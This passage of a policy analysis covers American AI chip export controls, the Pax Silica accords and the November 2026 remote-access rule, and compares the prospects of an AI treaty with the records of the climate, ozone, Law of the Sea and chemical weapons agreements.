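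In October 2023 the United States set the threshold for American content at zero for some older ASML machines, which made them subject to American licensing when shipped to certain Chinese factories. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls. By cooperating, a partner can therefore keep control over its companies' exports that American officials may otherwise take.

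### The diffusion rule and the Gulf deals

Biden's diffusion rule of January 2025 tried to control who could buy advanced chips worldwide, without giving other countries a vote. It let 18 close allies buy them almost freely and kept chips from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries faced a basic cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, though they or their companies could qualify for more.

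The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, as Trump was beginning a tour of the Gulf, that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal it until November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Trump preferred to bargain with buyers one at a time. During his tour, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough power for more than three million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly 70 times the basic cap. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it was building at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer chips each to one Emirati and one Saudi company, subject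 to security and reporting conditions.

The administration also sought trade deals in Asia. *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Mintz, describes arrangements with Malaysia, Thailand and others that covered critical minerals. Malaysian companies promised to buy about $150 billion of American semiconductors, aircraft equipment and data-centre equipment over five years. Many of these understandings were nonbinding, but Mintz saw them as an effort to align Asian partners' export controls with American ones.

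### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. Helberg, who designed it, calls it an "action platform" and "Not another international bureaucracy" (The Tribune, *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*). The founding declaration covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models.

The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) points out that Pax Silica was not the first attempt of this kind. Biden launched a Minerals Security Partnership in 2022 and negotiated a binding supply-chain agreement with 13 Indo-Pacific countries, which entered into force in 2024. Pax Silica has a wider scope than either but imposes no legal duties. The European Commission confirmed the lack of legal duties in June 2026, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI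 independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The Netherlands and Taiwan each hold an important chokepoint in the chip supply chain, but neither signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch. The Netherlands attended without signing, according to *Pax Silica*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster KBS World. Taiwan never became a signatory. It endorsed the declaration in a separate joint statement with the United States, and Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* describes that statement as carefully worded. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so a separate statement probably made it easier for others to join.

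The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026 and India in February. The largest group joined at a summit in Washington in June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) lists the Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission, followed by Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. It puts the total at 22, while the Financial Times, as cited by Tao, reported 24.

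The declaration also became milder. NE Global printed the original text in *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, and the Lithuanian government's website has a different version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*.

| Subject | December 2025 text | Version on the Lithuanian site |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on suppliers | Reduce "coercive dependencies" | Reduce "excessive dependencies" |
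| Unfair trade | "State-backed overcapacity" and the policies of "third countries" | "Overcapacity", with no reference to third countries |
| Protecting technology | Coordinate enforcement against "countries or entities of concern" | Cooperate on enforcement, with no reference to such countries |
| Networks and data centres | Build "only trusted" networks | Build "trusted" networks |
| Donald Trump | Recalls his call for a new economic diplomacy | No reference |

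The milder version appears to be the current one, because the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 repeats its language on enforcement and excessive dependencies. The changes remove most of the phrases aimed at China, which would have made signing easier for governments that trade heavily with it. No official seems to have explained the changes publicly. The United States, which had objected to other people's wording in Paris, accepted weaker wording in its own document.

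France was still hostile and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that supporters think Europe cannot make enough advanced chips alone and should help shape the rules from inside. Critics think that signing ties Europe to technology and export controls that Washington defines.

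### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica countries signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which is about a page long.

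Most of the text defines what the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, communications networks, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories affirm that protecting both is "a shared endeavor".

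These definitions could matter later, since governments cannot coordinate controls until they agree on what to control. But the declaration lists no specific chips or machines and sets no deadlines. The signatories resolve to create working groups, and the State Department's introduction proposes five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and security. WAM, the Emirati state news agency, reports in *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) that officials at the signing discussed what the groups could deliver in six months.

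Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. No announcement of their signing seems to have appeared by early December. Their signatures matter because the ten that agreed on what to protect include neither the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, nor Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips.

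China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA's (2026) paraphrase of its spokeswoman's remarks. Trump still met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen a few days later.

### What members have to do

The accords ask much less of governments than American export rules ask of companies.

| Arrangement | What partners undertake | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
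| 2023 understandings | Japan and the Netherlands license listed equipment | Each government, under its own law | No published penalty, but the United States can extend its own rules |
| Gulf deals, 2025 | Prevent diversion of chips and invest in the United States | The Commerce Department, through licences | Refusal or loss of licences |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Cooperate on supply chains and investment security | Nobody | None |
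| San Francisco Declaration | Treat the protection of technology as a shared task | Nobody | None |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Data centres obtain a licence before giving Chinese companies large amounts of computing power | Suppliers, data centres and the Commerce Department | Penalties and loss of American technology |

A Pax Silica member that continued to buy Chinese equipment would not violate any legal duty. Other members could criticise it or leave it out of projects, but the founding document has no procedure for expelling members. American officials would have to use separate export rules to punish it.

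Money could also make membership valuable, but the sums so far are modest. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that the State Department had announced it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but found no records of how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. By comparison, a single advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but the public listing showed estimated funding of zero.

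The Senate Appropriations Committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica. The request is in an explanatory statement accompanying a spending bill, so it is weaker than a statutory reporting requirement.

### The rule on remote access

The Commerce Department announced a new export rule on the day of the San Francisco signing. Earlier rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. The new rule took effect on 19 November and covers data centres anywhere in the world.

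A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is

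12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

Such a cluster would draw about one megawatt, one five-thousandth of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. Linked data centres count together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its order between buildings.

The rule also binds foreign owners of chips that have already left the United States. A data centre above the limit has 90 days to get a licence, and suppliers must ask who its customers are and who owns them. The rule sets no minimum share of American content for foreign-made goods, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote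 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The same regulation requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the requirement took effect. Malaysia and Thailand made their trade arrangements with Washington 13 months earlier.

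These cases are the clearest evidence of how little protection an accord gives a partner. Including Qatar and the UAE, which already needed licences, three of the nine countries that signed with the United States in San Francisco now need American permission to buy the chips whose supply they agreed to secure. The exception to the licence requirement depends on a company's nationality, not on membership of Pax Silica.

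### Testing three of the reasons

American control of chokepoints explains the export rules well, because restricting computing power could slow Chinese AI companies in a way that most declarations on AI safety could not. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas data centres.

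Control explains Pax Silica less well, because much of the declaration concerns things the United States lacks. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Trump and Xi reached a truce later that month, and the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Pax Silica followed six weeks later. American officials had already been working on supply chains for years, but the truce showed why they wanted other sources of minerals.

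Choosing the members lets American officials keep China out and write the first draft. They seem to have picked countries with money, factories, ports or minerals, and they did not assemble a club of democracies like the one Amodei proposed. Helberg told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar had agreed that shared supply chains mattered more than "shared ideologies". Five of the nine partners in San Francisco (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) would have faced caps under Biden's diffusion rule. Adding members also meant giving up some of the original wording.

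Existing law gives the president more to bargain with in compute accords than in broad declarations, which may help explain the preference for compute accords. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, he can grant or refuse export licences, whereas he had little to withhold from a country that broke the Paris statement. The lack of a Senate vote cannot explain the preference, since broad declarations don't need one either.

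That authority has limits, and the remote-access rule may test them. The Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The administration then issued the rule without the bill. The 2018 law exempts export rules from most ordinary court review, so a company might struggle to challenge this one. Still, a foreign government could reasonably doubt how long the rule will last.

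### The conflict over exports

Both parties support competing with China, the fourth reason, but policymakers and chip makers disagree about how chip sales affect that competition. Chip makers and officials who favour exports argue that selling abroad keeps other countries dependent on American technology and pays for research. Security officials and many members of Congress argue that China is short of computing power, so each chip it buys narrows the American lead.

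Trump has sided with each camp. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, after Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied against it. In December, four days before the launch of Pax Silica, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

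The November 2026 rule was a victory for the security camp. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own rules, and WilmerHale sees the phrase as a sign of a split within the government. The Vanguard USA reported that Huang had resigned days earlier amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. The scandal may have weakened the case for exports, though the administration had begun preparing the rule before Huang resigned.

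The exporters kept some business, because American cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips can still build in Malaysia or Singapore without the new country licences. Pax Silica also has something for each side. Its members promise to protect sensitive technology, which security officials want, and the separate opportunity statement commits governments to growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). An accord that required members to buy only American chips, or to stop selling China machines, would force a choice between the two sides' goals.

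### Congress and the defence bill

Members of Congress have mostly tried to make the president stricter on chip exports. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have required chip makers to offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but negotiators left it out of the final law. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act the same month, but it had not become law when the Commerce Department issued its own rule.

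Sponsors like the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and a president who dislikes one provision can stop it only by vetoing the whole bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over other matters, and Congress overrode him. This year's main candidate for inclusion is the MATCH Act. According to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), it would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing of immersion deep ultraviolet machines for Chinese customers. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers were looking for Trump's approval before acting on stricter chip controls, so the Act's place in the final bill was still uncertain.

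Congress cannot order the Dutch government to control ASML's exports, so an American law on them would have to work through the American technology in ASML's machines, which includes light sources that a subsidiary makes in California. The Netherlands and France oppose the bill, called the MATCH Act. In 2023 American officials persuaded the Dutch to write and enforce their own controls, and the act would replace that bargain with the judgement of American legislators. If it became law, a Dutch government that was about to sign the San Francisco Declaration would have to explain to voters why a partner was regulating the country's most valuable company.

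Some European companies are already preparing for more American pressure. On 3 December IO+ reported that ASML, Airbus, Siemens and five others had formed a coalition to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology, with plans for their own chip design centres and AI infrastructure. ASML will find this hard, because it earns only about 1 percent of its revenue in Europe and sells its most advanced machines almost entirely to the United States and East Asia. But each American part that a European manufacturer replaces reduces American leverage, and a partner that no longer needs American chips has less reason to sign an American accord.

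## Comparison with climate, ozone and law-of-the-sea agreements

Under the chip accords, partners mostly agree to invest and to keep American technology away from China. A limit on advanced AI would require American companies to give something up. American politicians have considered agreements of that kind before, on greenhouse gases, chemicals that damage the ozone layer and mining on the ocean floor. The record of those agreements spans many more presidents, Senates and economic cycles than the AI record does, so it is a better test of the domestic explanations.

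### The climate convention of 1992

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change set up the annual climate conferences and asked industrialised countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States ratified it quickly. According to George H. W. Bush's *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification* (1992), he signed the convention in June, sent it to the Senate on 8 September, received the Senate's consent on 7 October and ratified it six days later.

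The Senate approved the Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 even though President Bush was a Republican facing a Democratic Senate, unemployment was above 7 percent, and the presidential election was four weeks away. The vote had no recorded tally. The official transcript, the Congressional Record's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), shows that senators stood to be counted and the chair announced a two-thirds majority, though later accounts describe a voice vote or a unanimous one.

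The speeches show that the convention was easy to approve because it left the parties' disagreement over binding targets for later. American negotiators had kept such targets out of the text. Trent Lott, a Republican, praised that result and cited a forecast that holding emissions at their 1988 level through carbon taxes would eliminate more than 560,000 jobs. Joe Biden, then a senator, wanted targets but voted for the convention anyway, calling it "only a faint call to global action".

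Mitch McConnell feared that a future president would reinterpret the emissions aim in the UN climate convention as a binding promise. Before he supported the convention, he had the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee publicly assure him that any such change would come back to the Senate.

### Byrd-Hagel and the Kyoto Protocol

In 1995 the convention's members agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for industrialised countries only. The Senate objected before the talks ended, voting 95 to 0 on 25 July 1997 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution's 65 sponsors included 20 Democrats.

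In *S. Res. 98* (1997), the U.S. Senate opposed signing any climate agreement that would impose new limits on industrialised countries without "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same compliance period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution expressed the Senate's opinion and did not bind President Bill Clinton.

Before there was a deal, the senators had publicly stated which agreements they would accept, which Putnam calls a win-set. That should have helped American negotiators, who could truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything weaker, but it didn't get them commitments from developing countries, whose exemption was a premise of the talks.

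The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted that December, would have required the United States to cut its emissions to an average of 7 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. China and India had no targets. The Los Angeles Times (1997) quoted Byrd as saying that the protocol "does not meet the standard set by the Senate". The Clinton administration signed it anyway in November 1998, nine days after the midterm elections. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1998) said that Clinton would not submit it to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by key developing countries, and he never did.

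George W. Bush (2001), in *Text of a Letter from the President*, rejected Kyoto on both of the Senate's grounds and cited the 95 to 0 vote. The 1997 vote overstates how united senators were, because those who wanted a tougher global treaty and those who wanted none could both support the resolution. Senators worried more about economic harm in the boom of 1997, when unemployment was below 5 percent, than in the weak economy of 1992, presumably because Kyoto would have imposed costs and the 1992 convention did not.

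### The Paris Agreement

Diplomats designed the Paris Agreement of 2015 with the Senate in mind. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, who presided over the talks, warned that "if it comes to the Congress, they will refuse", according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Under the agreement, each country chooses its own emissions target, submits a new one every five years and reports on its progress, but the targets are not binding. On the last day of the talks, American lawyers got "shall" changed to "should" in a clause on rich countries' targets, because a binding duty would have strengthened the case for a Senate vote.

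Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 without Senate approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States Rejoins the Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2021), the State Department regarded Paris as an executive agreement that added no substantive legal obligations to those in the 1992 UN climate convention. China accepted the same binding requirements as the United States, which partly met the first condition of the Senate's 1997 Byrd-Hagel resolution, that developing countries also commit to limiting emissions.

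Critics at the Heritage Foundation argue that the Paris Agreement contains targets and timetables, so Obama broke the 1992 assurance that the Senate would vote on any such agreement. McConnell's concern was a binding commitment, though, and the Paris targets are voluntary, which weakens their argument. Still, without a vote, Obama had no evidence of Senate support, and his successor was free to leave the agreement.

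| Date it took effect | President | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2016 | Obama | The Paris Agreement entered into force with the United States as a member |
| 4 November 2020 | Trump | Left Paris, having announced the exit in June 2017 |
| 19 February 2021 | Biden | Rejoined Paris, having signed the papers on his first day in office |
| 27 January 2026 | Trump | Left Paris again, having ordered the exit on his first day back |
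| 27 February 2027 | Trump | Due to leave the 1992 framework convention |

The Paris Agreement's exit clause kept the United States in the agreement for nearly all of Trump's first term, according to the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025). A member cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Because Paris took effect four days before the 2016 election, Trump's withdrawal could not take effect until the day after the 2020 election, and the United States was out for only 107 days. By 2025 the three years had passed, so leaving took one year. An AI agreement with the same clause that took effect just before a presidential election could, at least on paper, bind the next president for nearly a whole term.

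The Senate-approved convention lasted longer, through five changes of party in the White House, before Trump gave notice of withdrawal. *United States of America* (2026), the United Nations' formal notice to governments, dates his notice to 27 February 2026. The United States remains a member until 27 February 2027, but it sent no official delegation to November's climate conference in Turkey. Democratic lawmakers and governors went instead. Encouraged by the midterm results, they promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*).

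The United States could quickly return to the UN climate treaty and the Paris Agreement. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, calculate that a new president could rejoin both within 120 days of taking office in 2029. They argue that the Senate's 1992 consent to the treaty is still valid, as does Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* (2026), though no court has ruled on the point. A Senate bill, described in Congress Docket's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026), would require a new vote for any return. The bill went to committee in January and will lapse when the new Congress meets.

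### Why the ozone treaty passed 83 to 0

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to freeze and then halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, air conditioners and solvents. The Senate approved it on 14 March 1988 after two minutes of debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. President Ronald Reagan, who ratified it, generally opposed new regulation, and his party held a minority of Senate seats.

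The science was not settled when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that at the time nobody had measured any increase in ultraviolet radiation at the ground, and most scientists thought the Antarctic ozone hole was an anomaly. He also recalled that the president's economic advisers helped settle a late dispute within the Reagan administration by concluding that the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs.

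The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. The protocol would have been worth joining even if the agency had overstated the benefits a hundredfold. The agency also estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion if the United States made the cuts alone, so the benefits would have exceeded the costs even if other countries cheated.

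For Kyoto, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the cost to the United States at $325 billion and the benefits at $12 billion. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) argues that such domestic calculations explain why the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol but not Kyoto. The Kyoto estimate came too late to influence the Byrd-Hagel vote, though senators had seen other gloomy forecasts. *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (Magraw, 2011) objects that Sunstein plays down the differences between the two problems and relies too much on cost-benefit analysis. A general American dislike of international rules cannot explain why the country led on ozone. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2011) points out that Britain did the reverse, resisting limits on CFCs and later supporting limits on greenhouse gases.

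American producers also had reasons to accept the treaty. Consumers had already turned away from aerosol sprays, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. A lawsuit by environmentalists had made further American rules likely, and producers preferred rules that also bound their European competitors. DuPont, the largest maker, was working on substitutes that would sell better once CFCs became scarce.

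That support had limits. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's chronology, *Additional Dates of Interest*, notes that in the same month as the Senate vote, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. The company changed its mind three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont had accepted a cut that applied to everyone well before it was willing to make one alone.

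The Montreal Protocol also required its members to restrict trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that this was meant to stop production from moving abroad. A country that refused to join would lose customers instead of gaining them.

A later vote suggests the approach can still work in a polarised Senate. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many products. American manufacturers supported it, and in 2020 Congress passed a law requiring similar cuts. In September 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour.

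### The Law of the Sea and its few opponents

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets how far a country's waters extend, protects the passage of ships and puts mining of the international seabed under an authority based in Jamaica. Reagan refused to sign it in 1982 because of the mining rules but accepted most of the rest. Negotiators rewrote those rules in 1994, and Clinton sent the convention to the Senate that October. Thimm (2016), in *The United States and Multilateral Treaties*, counts every president from Reagan to Obama as a supporter, which overstates Reagan's support.

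The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has had unusually strong support within the United States. Military leaders wanted firm legal rights of passage for their ships, oil companies wanted secure claims to the seabed off the American coast, and the US Chamber of Commerce also supported it. Opponents were mainly conservatives who disliked giving an international body authority over seabed mining and a share of the revenue.

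Jesse Helms held no hearings on the Law of the Sea Convention while he chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. After he left, the committee approved it 19 to 0 in 2004 and 17 to 4 in 2007. Neither Bill Frist, the Republican majority leader in 2004, nor Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader in 2007, brought it to a floor vote. Kelley and Pevehouse's opportunity-cost theory predicts this for a treaty with a few determined opponents and almost no public following.

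Delay hurt the Law of the Sea Convention's chances in the Senate. When John Kerry held new hearings in 2012, 34 Republican senators said they would vote against ratification, just enough to defeat it. Opponents had once relied on delay to block the treaty, but now they had the votes, partly because the 2010 election had brought in more conservative senators.

Supporters also had less reason to fight for the convention than one would expect from the list of endorsements. The United States treats most of it as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined, so the navy already claims the rights of passage it wants. In April 2025 Trump moved the country further from the convention by ordering officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law, bypassing the International Seabed Authority.

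### How the domestic explanations fare

| Agreement | Cost to American firms | What rivals had to do | Legal form | Party split | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention, 1992 | Almost none | Report emissions, with no binding targets | Article II treaty | Both parties in favour | Approved in a month; exit due in 2027 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | High | Europe and Japan had targets; China and India had none | Article II treaty, never transmitted | 95 to 0 against a deal of this kind | Signed, then rejected |
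| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Depends on the target the president sets | China set its own target and reported on it | Executive agreement | Democrats joined, Republicans left | Joined twice, left twice |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Low, with substitutes to sell | Europe and Japan made the same cuts; poorer countries could wait ten years | Article II treaty | 83 to 0 in favour | Ratified within seven months |
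| Law of the Sea, 1982 | Low, except for seabed miners | Most rivals, including China and Russia, are members | Article II treaty | Democrats mostly in favour, Republicans divided | No Senate vote since transmittal in 1994 |

Divided government explains little about which of these treaties the Senate approved. It approved the Montreal Protocol and the climate convention when a Republican president faced a Democratic majority. It did not vote on the Law of the Sea convention in 2009 or 2010, when Democrats held the White House and close to 60 Senate seats. Election timing also explains little, since both approved treaties passed in presidential election years.

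Cost to American companies is a better guide, and it seems to determine how much senators care about rivals. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries a ten-year delay, which would have failed the first Byrd-Hagel condition that they make commitments within the same period as richer countries, yet no senator voted against the protocol. Senators tolerate a competitor's exemption when compliance is cheap and the benefits at home are large, but it becomes their main objection when compliance is expensive.

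The United States may not ratify even a low-cost treaty, as the Law of the Sea shows, unless somebody wants it enough to spend floor time on it. These five cases are well known, and a larger sample might look different. The legal scholar Nico Krisch, whom Thimm cites, found that the United States had ratified 24 of the 38 UN treaties that more than half the world's countries had joined, or 63 percent, compared with a world average of 76 percent. The United States therefore stays out of such treaties more often than the average country, but it joins most of them.

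### Which of them AI resembles

AI summit declarations most resemble the 1992 climate convention. Both require almost nothing, so governments with opposite views can sign them and argue over whatever comes next. Unlike the convention, a declaration doesn't go to the Senate, so a later president has no standing Senate consent to rely on.

A binding limit on the development of advanced AI looks more like the Kyoto Protocol. American companies would bear heavy costs immediately, while the benefits would be uncertain and shared with the whole world. Senators would ask what the agreement required of China, and the Trump administration already opposes a slowdown because it says China would catch up. Senators could also object on economic grounds, since AI investment supplies a noticeable share of growth.

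But the first Byrd-Hagel condition, that developing countries also take on commitments, would be easier to satisfy for AI. The resolution referred to 129 developing countries that Kyoto was going to exempt, and many of them could fairly say that richer countries had caused most of the problem. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most advanced AI models, so an agreement that bound China would answer most of the objection to exempting developing countries. That could change if training such models became cheap enough for many more countries.

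One argument for an ozone-style agreement is that AI has few leading developers, and some of them have asked for limits that would bind their competitors, much as DuPont did. Another is that the United States and its partners control the supply of advanced chips, so members could refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out, similar to the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol.

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and the company could sell its customers substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI and have no substitute for a more capable model. A country that kept making CFCs gained a modest market, whereas one that kept improving its AI might gain a military advantage. Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did the same, but few American officials believe that about slowing AI.

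Nobody has an estimate for AI as one-sided as the one for ozone, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a limit would cost the United States $1 trillion, and that officials value each life at $13 million, roughly the figure that American regulators use. The lives of 340 million Americans are then worth about $4.4 quadrillion. The limit pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by

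$1 trillion ÷ $4,400 trillion ≈ 0.02 percent,

or about one in 4,400. Someone who thinks that advanced AI has even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and that the limit would remove a small part of that risk, will see another Montreal. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see another Kyoto. There are no measurements that could settle the matter as the ozone readings did, so the two sides could look at the same treaty and reach opposite conclusions for a long time.

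The Law of the Sea is the most likely precedent for an AI treaty that most senators would accept but few would fight for. An international body with authority over American companies would attract the same conservative opposition. Public worry about AI is much stronger than interest in the seabed ever was, which should make a majority leader more willing to spend Senate time on the treaty. Refusing an AI treaty would also leave the United States with less than refusing the Law of the Sea did, because there is no customary law on AI to fall back on.

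AI changes faster than the subjects of the climate, ozone and law-of-the-sea agreements. The Law of the Sea Convention took nine years to negotiate and has been before the Senate for another 32. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol and the climate convention within months, but even at that pace, a threshold written into an AI treaty could be out of date before the treaty took effect.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, which binds every member without a new ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that members must ratify, such as Kigali. An AI treaty could let members adjust a limit on computing power in the same way. The Senate accepted that arrangement for CFCs, when the costs were small. For AI, senators would probably want an assurance like the one McConnell got in 1992 that any tighter limit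 would come back to them for a vote.

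## When the United States accepts inspection and joint enforcement

If an AI treaty let its members tighten a limit on computing power, they would still need a way to find out who was exceeding it. Joint enforcement can range from filing a yearly report to accepting a penalty that foreign judges approve, and American governments have accepted some forms much more readily than others.

### From reporting to penalties

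The table orders the main forms of enforcement by how far they intrude on a government's control of its own affairs.

| Form | What a government accepts | Example outside AI | Nearest AI arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sends others information about its own conduct | Yearly declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Companies' voluntary reports under the G7 Hiroshima process |
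| Notification | Warns others quickly of an incident or a missile launch | American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres | The US-China incident channel |
| Shared testing | Measures something together with other governments | American and Soviet scientists measuring each other's nuclear tests in 1988 | Joint exercises in the network of AI safety institutes |
| On-site inspection | Admits foreign inspectors | New START | None |
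| International judgment | Lets outsiders rule on whether it broke the rules | Panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | None |
| Penalties | Puts up with punishment that an international body has authorised | Retaliatory tariffs under WTO rules | None |

An agreement can have joint enforcement without inspection. The WTO, for example, judges disputes and authorises penalties but doesn't need inspectors, because most tariffs and subsidies are public. No AI arrangement that the United States has joined goes beyond shared testing, and Pax Silica has no checks at all. The Commerce Department penalises violations of American export rules, but it acts alone, so this is not joint enforcement.

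### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and subjects military sites and private chemical plants to inspection. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any site in another member's territory. The host may cover sensitive equipment but may not refuse entry.

George H. W. Bush signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the Senate approved it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it. Thimm's chapter on the case is titled "Barely Ratified", although the convention received seven more votes than it needed. To win the vote, Bill Clinton had to agree to reorganise the foreign affairs agencies, as Jesse Helms wanted.

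The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent instead. One required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. Another required a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner refused consent.

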